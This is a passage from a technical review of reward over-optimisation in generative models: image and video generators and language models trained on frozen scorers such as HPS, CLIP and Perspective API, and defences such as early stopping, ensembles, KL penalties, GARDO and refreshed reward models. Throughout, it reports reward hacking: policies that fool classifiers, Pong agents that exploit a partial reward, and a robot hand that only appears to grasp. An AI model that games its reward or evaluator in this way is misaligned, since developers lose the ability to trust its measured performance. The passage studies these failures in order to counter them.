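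Held-out quality fell in every run that Lin and colleagues checked. When MeanFlowNFT reached an accuracy of 0.850, HPSv3 had dropped from 12.86 to 10.64 and ImageReward from 1.233 to 0.887. DMDAWM reached 0.936 after 200 rounds, but HPSv3 had fallen to 5.05 and ImageReward to 0.092. These numbers are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because Lin and colleagues measured DMDAWM later and at a higher accuracy. Still, a drop this large means the images became much worse in other respects.

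Such damage does not always occur. In the results that Luo and colleagues reproduce, Flow-GRPO raised OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 on the ordinary version of the same model, while the aesthetic score fell only from 5.39 to 5.32 and ImageReward rose. The two experiments differ in the number of sampling steps, the method of keeping the model close to its starting point and the prompts used to check quality, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

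### Video and numerical precision

Reward gradients lost their advantage when Lin and colleagues turned to video. They tuned a four-step version of Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward combined two scores based on HPSv3 with scores for motion quality and text alignment from the VideoAlign model. The VideoAlign software reads finished video files and decodes them itself, so no gradient runs from its scores to the generator.

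DMDNFT raised the reward from 16.54 to 17.93, while ReFL and FewStepOPSD lowered it slightly, to 16.46 and 16.26. Those two also used more GPU-hours (2,426 and 2,623) than the score-only methods (1,631 to 1,824).

An inaccurate gradient is a more likely cause of this than the missing VideoAlign gradients, which can't explain much because the HPSv3 scores make up 96% of the reward and even those fell slightly under the reward-gradient methods. To save memory, Lin and colleagues decoded one compressed frame at a time, although the decoder normally uses earlier frames as context. In a test with two frames, this gave a gradient 79 degrees away from the one for decoding them together. Decoding them together needed 126 GB of memory.

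They found and fixed another error in the scorer. HPSv3's released weights use bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Compared with ordinary 32-bit numbers, this changed the score by only about 0.003 but rotated its gradient by 76 degrees on average. A step in that direction moves only about 24% as far along the correct gradient as a step of the same length that follows it. The change would hardly affect a policy gradient, which uses only the score. Since a correct score doesn't guarantee a correct gradient, anyone who backpropagates through a scorer should check the gradient too.

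DMDNFT's videos were not better overall, despite its higher reward. Its text-alignment score fell from 1.85 to 1.68, and its videos had the least motion of any method. On VBench, a held-out video benchmark, it came last with 83.38, although the seven methods were all within 0.32 points of each other.

### TDM-R1: learning a reward that can be differentiated

A non-differentiable reward can also train a second network whose output is differentiable. Value learning does this for robots, and Luo and colleagues' TDM-R1 applies the idea to image generators that need only four steps. It repeats the following procedure:

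1. The generator makes a group of images for a prompt, and the real scorer rates them.
2. The surrogate, a second diffusion model, learns to give higher rewards to the images that scored above the group's mean.
3. The generator follows the surrogate's gradient, with a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

The surrogate defines its reward in the same way as DPO. An image gets a high reward if the second diffusion model makes it more likely than a reference model does:

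r̃(x, c) ≈ β E[ log( p_φ(path | c) / p_ref(path | c) ) ] + β log Z(c)

The average is over noisy paths that lead to x. The training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from preference learning, but it compares the above-average images with the rest of the group instead of one image with another. Each image's weight is the size of its advantage.

The four captions in the GRPO example had advantages of −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 and −1.15, so the good side has a total weight of 1.61 and the bad side has 0.23 + 0.23 + 1.15 = 1.61. The two totals are always equal because the advantages add up to zero, so the unknown term β log Z(c) cancels, as it does in DPO.

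The surrogate also rates unfinished images. TDM-R1 uses a deterministic sampler, so each unfinished image leads to exactly one finished image and can be given that image's score. With a random sampler, the same unfinished image could lead to good or bad results, so one score would be a noisy estimate of its value. When Luo and colleagues tried a random sampler, training was slower and ended at a lower reward.

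Training on GenEval raised the four-step model's score from 0.61 to 0.92. The original model, which runs its network 80 times per image, scores 0.63. The held-out aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.41 to 5.42, and held-out ImageReward rose from 0.99 to 1.11. Training on OCR accuracy raised that accuracy from 0.55 to 0.95, and ImageReward rose to 1.09. These OCR results are much better than those of Lin and colleagues, whose OCR runs lost quality, though the two groups used different prompts and different four-step models.

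Luo and colleagues also tested a frozen surrogate from an earlier training run. With it, the generator learned more slowly and ended up rendering text worse than with a surrogate that kept learning. They suggest that the frozen surrogate had not learned from images like the new generator's and could not adapt to that generator's current mistakes. Updating the surrogate keeps it close to the real scorers, GenEval and the OCR program, but those stay frozen, so the generator can still learn to exploit their errors.

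### Do reward gradients lead to more reward hacking?

A plausible reason to expect this is that a policy gradient can only reinforce images the model has already produced, while a reward gradient points to whatever change in the pixels raises the score fastest, even if a person would see no improvement. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization* warns about this.

Clark and colleagues deliberately demonstrated the mechanism by rewarding a generator when a classifier mistook its pictures of mice, dogs and bears for cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, which was enough to fool the classifier. In ordinary DRaFT training on the LAION score, the model eventually began to produce nearly the same high-scoring image every time. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the score rose but image quality declined after many updates.

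Lin and colleagues' runs give the concern some support. For both reward-gradient methods, the aesthetic score and HPSv3 peaked within 100 rounds and then fell while the training reward kept rising. FewStepOPSD's aesthetic score fell from 6.09 after 100 rounds to 5.91 after 400. However, GenEval2 and OCR accuracy improved over the same period.

Comparing methods after the same number of rounds is misleading, because reward-gradient methods raise the reward much further in that time. Comparing them at similar rewards is fairer. After 100 rounds, or about 7 hours, FewStepOPSD had a training reward of 1.570, more than any score-only method reached in 400. Its aesthetic score of 6.09 was slightly above the best of theirs, 6.04, but its OCR accuracy of 0.405 was below the NFT methods' 0.448 and 0.461. These results don't show that gradients cause more hacking for the same gain in reward.

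Score-only methods also produced some of the worst cases. DDPO learned to fool LLaVA with written numbers, and DMDAWM lost most of its ImageReward score while learning to draw text. The choice of reward and the length of training therefore seem to matter more than whether the method uses the reward's gradient.

Reward-gradient methods are riskier to leave unattended because they are fast enough to pass the best checkpoint within a few hours. Frequent checks on held-out measures help, and so does weakening the tuning afterwards. Clark and colleagues did this by multiplying the LoRA weights by a number below 1, which moves the model back towards its original state. When they trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, this worked better than early stopping or a KL penalty. Increasing dropout in the scorer, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, did not prevent the collapse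 to similar images.

A proper test of the claim would compare both kinds of method at equal training rewards, over several runs. People should judge the images, because the aesthetic score and ImageReward miss many malformed objects, as Hong and colleagues' paired images showed.

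## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a frozen scorer?

The score keeps rising, while the quality it is meant to measure usually rises at first, then levels off and often falls. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*, and it is how reward hacking usually shows up in training curves. Stopping early, combining scorers and penalising movement away from the starting model all limit the damage. Retraining the scorer on fresh judgements of the current policy's outputs also corrects some of the scorer's mistakes, but it takes the most human time.

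### Why optimisation finds the scorer's mistakes

A reward model is trained on a limited set of outputs, often samples from the starting model, and it is most accurate on outputs that resemble them. As training changes the policy, it produces outputs unlike any in the reward model's data. The reward model scores some of these too high and others too low. Because the policy learns to produce whatever scores high, it produces more of the overrated outputs and fewer of the underrated ones.

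Even purely random errors have this effect. Suppose the quality of a model's outputs has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent random error of the same size. A user samples 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner's score averages 3.55, but its quality averages only 1.77, because the winner is usually both good and lucky. For normally distributed quality and error with means of zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that

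expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances, half of the score is real.

Random error of this kind wastes effort, but more search still gives better outputs. Quality falls only if the scorer is badly wrong about some unusual outputs. For example, one output in 1,000 might have a quality of −1 but get a score of 10.

| Samples to choose from | Score, random error only | Quality, random error only | Score, with overrated outputs | Quality, with overrated outputs |
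|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 10.00 | −1.00 |

If a frozen scorer overrates 0.1% of a model's outputs so much that they outscore all the others, ten samples will include one of them about 1% of the time, and a thousand samples about 63% of the time. Whenever one is included, it gets the highest score and is selected. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the flaw because it affects so few outputs.

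Reinforcement learning can reach the scorer's flaw with fewer samples. Once the policy produces an output that the scorer overrates, that output's large advantage makes similar outputs more likely in the next batch.

Gao and colleagues call the loss from random error *regressional* and the failure on unusual outputs *extremal*. Both terms come from a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In an extremal failure, for example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the length at which they stop improving.

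### The first measurements

Human judgements cost too much to measure this effect precisely, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter *gold* reward model from the InstructGPT work, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a frozen proxy and tracked the scores from both reward models. They used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and best-of-n selection.

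On average, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score as a function of d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly losses offset it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β moves both peaks to a larger d. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or a KL of 4. The KL for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to about 150 samples.

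Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, but β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, which made the peak later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Making four passes over the same comparisons didn't improve the proxies, but making one pass over four times as many comparisons did.

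A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

Individual prompts can behave differently from the average. In one example, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, and scored 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and scored 0.95 and 0.55. A developer who reads a few samples could easily miss the average trend or infer a false one.

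The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the true measure of quality, so it leaves out the errors of real labellers, who sometimes choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which theirs could not do.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, so it is not specific to OpenAI's models. They also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

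Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related methods, measuring quality by GPT-4's preference for the model's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. DPO has the same problem because its implicit reward is learned from the same limited set of comparisons as a frozen reward model.

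Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL from the starting policy, then

gain in quality ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The bound has a simple interpretation. The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Moving the policy by K is worth roughly as much as choosing among e^K samples, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The smaller of these two numbers limits the gain.

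The useful KL therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by log 10, or about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the square root is hard to confirm, but the returns from more data clearly diminish fast. The rule is less certain for reinforcement learning because the experiments selected or reweighted responses from fixed pools of 8,192. This limits best-of-n to a KL of about 8, while PPO runs can pass 200.

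### A frozen reward in Pong

An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), compared frozen and refreshed reward models directly. It used RLHF to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips of one to two seconds, and they kept comparing new clips of the agent's current behaviour throughout training.

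In one variant, all comparisons came from the beginning of training, so the reward model was trained only on the behaviour of an untrained agent, and performance was poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward.

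This test used the game's real score to decide every comparison, so all the labels were correct and human error cannot explain the result. But the labels covered the wrong situations, with few examples of winning a point, because they came from an agent that had barely learned to return the ball.

### Image generators and malformed objects

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens, on four rewards: the preference score HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a vision-language model called ORM that checks whether an image fits its prompt, and the sum of HPS and the detector score. They tracked these scores and several others over about 3,000 training steps.

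Each reward mainly improved the metrics most similar to it. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered object correctness and agreement with the prompt. That run's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on the detector or on ORM raised the corresponding score but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and another measure of image quality.

Training on HPS produced pictures with oversaturated colours, while training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains more balanced, but the colours stayed unrealistic because HPS still dominated the training.

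All four rewards also allowed malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The paired test described earlier explains why, since the scorers often rated the well-formed image no higher than the faulty one. In one pair showing shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave 0.329 to the well-formed image and 0.336 to the faulty one. The detector gave both 0.4, and ORM gave both a perfect 1.0. Training a policy on any of these three rewards would therefore not discourage the fault.

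Hong and colleagues' own scorer, ArtifactReward, was the most accurate on these pairs. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model, and changes only its instructions:

1. People label about 200 generated images as faulty or not.
2. The model receives a simple question about whether the image has unrealistic artifacts, and answers it for the labelled images.
3. A language model studies some of the wrong answers and rewrites the question.
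4. The procedure keeps the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability, and repeats.

One resulting instruction lists specific faults, such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the total probability of "yes" and "no", so an image scores high if the model classifies it as free of artifacts.

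Hong and colleagues added this score to the existing rewards and retrained. They evaluated the results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The benchmark's overall score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetics at 10%.

| Model | Reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | None (untuned) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
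| | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | None (untuned) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

The 7B model showed clear reward hacking. Training on HPS made its images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt, and its overall score fell below that of the untuned model. The 1B model improved in every respect, even when trained on HPS alone. It started from a much lower level, so an imperfect reward could still improve it a lot.

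ArtifactReward raised realism for both model sizes and every reward that Hong and colleagues tried. Aesthetic scores fell whenever HPS was part of the reward, which they attribute to less exaggerated colours. The evidence would be stronger if people had graded the images, since GPT-4o and Qwen are both vision-language models and may miss the same faults. ArtifactReward is also a frozen scorer, and it ranked 39 of the 202 pairs incorrectly. It addresses one known weakness, but a policy that trains on it for long enough may learn to exploit others.

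### KL penalties

A KL penalty limits how strongly the policy can exploit an error in the scorer. Suppose two outputs are equally good and equally likely under the starting model, but one of them scores 0.5 too high. Under the best policy for the penalised objective, the overrated output is e^(0.5/β) times as likely as the other, which is 148 times with β = 0.1 and 2.7 times with β = 0.5. The penalty has the same effect on an output that really is better by 0.5, so it reduces real improvement as well as exploitation.

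In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller KL but did not change the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimisation of a single reward model with a penalty of β = 0.2, but the final gold score was considerably lower.

A weak KL penalty is still a sensible default. It needs no extra labels, only a copy of the starting model for comparison. A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking by itself usually removes too much of the improvement.

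### Early stopping on a held-out evaluator

With early stopping, the developer regularly scores the model with a held-out evaluator and keeps the checkpoint that scores highest. Gao and colleagues' curves are good evidence that such a peak exists, but the researchers could locate it only because they had the gold model. A real project has no gold model, so it needs human raters or a scorer with different weaknesses from the one being optimised.

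An evaluator closely related to the reward can fail to show when image quality has peaked. When Hong and colleagues trained on HPS, the aesthetic score rose with the reward even as the images became less faithful to their prompts, so a developer watching only those two scores would have kept training. Black and colleagues avoided this problem with DDPO by choosing checkpoints by eye, which works for a few runs but is hard to do for many.

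Deciding when to stop mostly takes evaluation time, and a pilot run might reduce it. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested peaked at almost the same KL, so a small policy could help predict when to stop a larger one trained with the same scorer and method. Two sizes are not much evidence, though, and the larger model would still need its own checks.

Early stopping is the first defence to set up, because the measurements it requires also show whether the other defences work. It cannot improve the result beyond the peak.

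### Ensembles of scorers

If reward models make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them will probably not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

R = mean − λ × variance

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and another 2.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Both answers have a mean of 0.8, but the second reaches it only because one model gave it 2.0. Taking the minimum favours the first answer, by 0.7 to 0.4. The penalised mean with λ = 0.5 also favours it, by 0.80 to 0.62.

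With best-of-n, these two methods showed no over-optimisation up to 12,500 samples, even with noisy labels, while the plain mean did. With PPO, they reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, prevented it without a notable loss in gold score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but some forms persisted because every member had similar error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one that is best for the average reward model, which keeps any bias the members share. If each model's error has a shared part with variance 0.25 and an independent part with variance 1, the average of k models has an error variance of 0.25 + 1/k, which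 is 1.25 for one model and 0.45 for five, and never falls below 0.25.

These findings are compatible. Coste and colleagues' main reward models had only 44 million parameters and often learned from noisy labels, so many of their errors were probably independent. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific exploits that survived ensembling. They found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

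Scoring with five models takes about five times the computation of scoring with one. Fine-tuning five copies of one pretrained model takes fairly little computation, but pretraining five models takes a lot. For images, PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic score could all inherit the same weaknesses from CLIP, so an ensemble of the three could have them too.

### Penalising only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every output also slows the good changes. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, instead apply it only where the reward looks untrustworthy. They compare the training reward with two auxiliary scorers, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each scorer, w is the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats, and its uncertainty is

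U = w(training reward) − average w(auxiliary scorers)

Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on OCR accuracy but 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its uncertainty is the OCR figure minus the average of the other two, 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so it may be an exploit. If it beat 90% on aesthetics and 80% on ImageReward, its uncertainty would be 0.10. GARDO applies the KL penalty to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

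GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with the current policy, so that the penalty does not limit later progress. It multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, which encourages variety.

He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. Diversity in the table is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

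| Method | GenEval (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty protected image quality but achieved little more than half of the possible gain in GenEval. GARDO achieved the full gain and kept most of the quality, though HPSv3 still fell below its starting value. A sizeable part of this result came from the diversity term, without which HPSv3 was only 8.61. GARDO did even better when the reward was OCR accuracy, which reached 0.92 after 600 steps while HPSv3 stayed at 9.75.

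These results are promising, but the comparison covers every method only at the same number of steps, so it leaves out earlier checkpoints of the run without a penalty and longer training with the ordinary penalty. Replacing the reference model also removes the fixed limit on how far the policy can drift. When OCR training continued to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose to 0.96 but the HPSv3 score slipped to 9.51, so long runs still need held-out checks.

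GARDO mainly requires a pair of auxiliary scorers that can detect what the training reward misses. The two that He and colleagues used take little computation, but in Hong and colleagues' paired test one of them, the aesthetic score, was worse than chance at detecting malformed objects. Still, OCR accuracy improved much faster when He and colleagues used the auxiliary scorers to choose which images to penalise than when they trained on a weighted sum of the training reward and both auxiliary scores.

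Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, survey several related defences. DDRL keeps the policy close to real data instead of the starting model's outputs. GRPO-Guard recentres the importance ratios, which drift below 1 during training, so that a clipping range centred on 1 limits updates properly again.

### Refreshing the scorer

Refreshing means collecting judgements of the current policy's outputs, retraining the reward model on them and then continuing to train the policy. The reward model then learns from the outputs the policy produces, including those that exploited its earlier mistakes. The endless rallies in Pong came from training against a reward model that was not refreshed.

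Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds with a fresh reward model each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Taken literally, this formula makes the highest achievable gold score proportional to k, so four rounds would quadruple it. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

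In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. The first round's policy collapsed to a negative gold score once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

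The best version trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Part of its advantage came from having more data, but fresh data also helped by itself. A version that used only the latest round's comparisons, and so had no more data than the first round, also avoided the collapse.

The policy's starting point in each round also matters, and restarting from the original model worked best. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of randomness in the policy's outputs, which leaves reinforcement learning with few alternatives to reinforce. A developer who discovers reward hacking late should therefore go back to an early checkpoint instead of continuing to train the over-optimised policy.

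Restarting means training the policy again each round, and training on all the comparisons takes longer as they accumulate. The cost of human labels varies much more between tasks. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 comparisons of game clips took five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for compute. Comparing summaries takes minutes per pair, and comparing medical reports requires experts.

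For new labels to help, the labellers must also be able to recognise the fault. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Labellers making more comparisons from the same camera angle would have continued to reward this behaviour.

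## When is a pretrained scorer unavailable or unsuited to a new domain?

Stopping early, combining scorers and refreshing them all require a usable scorer when training starts. In a new domain, there may be no scorer for the data, the project may be unable to use the one that exists, or its scores may have little to do with quality. The last problem is the easiest to miss because the training code still runs and the reward can still rise. A test on a few hundred labelled examples can often detect it before training begins.

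### No scorer exists for the data

CLIP compares ordinary colour images with English text, whereas the European satellite mission Sentinel-2 records 13 bands of light, including several in the infrared. *Mind the Modality Gap* (Zavras, Michail and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual image-text datasets for remote sensing contain only aerial photographs and very detailed commercial satellite images. CLIP's contrastive training needs matching pairs of images and text, and these datasets had none for Sentinel-2, so a team that wanted to reward a model for describing Sentinel-2 data had no ready-made scorer.

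The team could build a colour picture from the red, green and blue bands and give that to CLIP, but this discards the other ten bands. If two fields differ only in the infrared, CLIP receives identical pictures and returns the same score, so training on that reward would not teach the policy to distinguish them. Zavras and colleagues instead built a new scorer by training a satellite network to match CLIP's vectors.

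Pretrained scorers have similar gaps in the languages they cover. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP advises limiting its use to English, because OpenAI did not purposely train or evaluate it on any other language.

### A scorer exists but the project cannot use it

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that rates how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. At least two papers have used it as a reward for language models, with

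reward = 1 − Perspective(y)

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) also rewarded each sentence by how much it lowered the answer's toxicity score. If a sentence raises the score of the answer so far from 0.10 to 0.40, it earns −0.30. This reduced toxicity in fewer training steps than giving one reward for the whole answer. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used Perspective both to train its model and to evaluate it.

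Nobody will be able to repeat these experiments after this month. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 241 papers on the service in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, have published the service's scores for 5.9 million existing texts. That archive is useful for comparing classifiers but cannot serve as a reward, because reinforcement learning needs scores for texts the policy has just written.

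Even before the announcement, the service was unreliable as a frozen scorer because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net drop of 49% in the number labelled toxic. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. If a policy were trained through such a service, its reward could change halfway through a run, and its developers would have no way to tell.

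Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, handles seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. If Perspective is withdrawn, a project therefore cannot switch to Detoxify for at least eleven of those languages.

A scorer may also be available online even though its developer advises against the intended use. In CLIP's model card, OpenAI puts "any deployed use case" out of scope, whether commercial or not, and recommends thorough testing in the domain even before using CLIP for image search in a constrained setting. The Hugging Face model card for PLIP, a version of CLIP for pathology images, repeats these limits. A company has to check both the model card, which gives guidance about what the developer has tested, and the licence, which gives legal permission. Using CLIP as a reward in a research experiment fits the purpose stated in its model card, but it is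 less clear whether a product tuned on CLIP's scores counts as a deployed use of CLIP.

A scorer can also be too slow when a policy produces millions of images, even without backpropagation. *Reward-Zero* (2026), which rewards simulated robots, reports about 5 milliseconds per frame for comparing CLIP vectors and about 2 seconds for having a vision-language model write a caption. At those speeds, comparing CLIP vectors for a million frames would take about 1.4 hours on one machine, while captioning them would take about 23 days.

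### The scorer runs, but its scores are uninformative

Simulated control provides some of the clearest examples of an unsuited scorer, because the simulator's images often look nothing like CLIP's training data. The policy moves a robot or a vehicle, the simulator renders an image of the result, and the reward is CLIP's similarity between that image and a description of the goal. With this method, nobody has to write a reward formula for a task such as kneeling.

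In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's score as the reward for tasks including the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The usual simulator draws a bare curve and a simple car. With these images, CLIP's score was highest roughly at the top of the hill, but it varied so irregularly along the slope that no agent learned the task. When they gave the mountain and the car realistic textures and applied the correction described below, the score rose much more smoothly towards the top, and agents succeeded every time under most settings. The physics and the goal were the same in both versions, so the failure came from the scorer.

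The same effect appeared with a simulated humanoid. With the original graphics, the trained humanoid knelt in 36% of test episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it further to 100%.

The size of CLIP mattered even more. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel with four versions of CLIP. The success rate was 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14, and 0% with the other three. With the largest version, the humanoid also learned to stand up, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in only 64% of episodes and never learned to cross its arms. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish these poses well enough from ordinary standing. The humanoid also never learned to stand on one leg, but its round feet may make that impossible. A member of the team judged the episodes,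 so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but leniency is unlikely to explain a difference between 0% and 100%.

### Goal-baseline regularisation

A picture's similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" depends on the pose, but also on the background, the lighting and how much the figure looks like a robot. Rocamonde and colleagues tried to remove the irrelevant part with a second description of the scene that leaves out the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let s be CLIP's vector for the picture, g the vector for the goal and b the vector for the baseline description, all scaled to length 1. The reward is

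R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where L is the straight line through b and g, and proj_L(s) is the point on that line closest to s. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. With α = 1 only the position along the line from b to g counts.

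Suppose the two descriptions have a cosine of 0.90 with each other, and the simulator draws three pictures.

| Picture | Cosine with goal | Cosine with baseline | Reward, α = 0 | Reward, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.984 |
| Standing, other background | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.984 |
| Kneeling | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.996 |

The ordinary reward ranks the second picture highest because its background raises both similarities. With α = 1, the reward depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so the background has no effect and the kneeling picture ranks highest. But the line may miss something relevant to the task, so Rocamonde and colleagues tuned α and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1. On kneeling, the correction made the reward agree better with human labels for every size of CLIP, especially the smaller ones, though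 the successful humanoid runs did not use it.

The correction cannot restore information that CLIP's vectors lack. *ARM-FM* (2025) used it in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles on a plain grid where a red triangle represents the agent and a coloured outline represents a door. Agents trained on the CLIP reward made no progress on any puzzle tested. Some goals also described past events, such as picking up two keys and opening two doors, which are hard to confirm from a single picture.

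### Other rewards for agents

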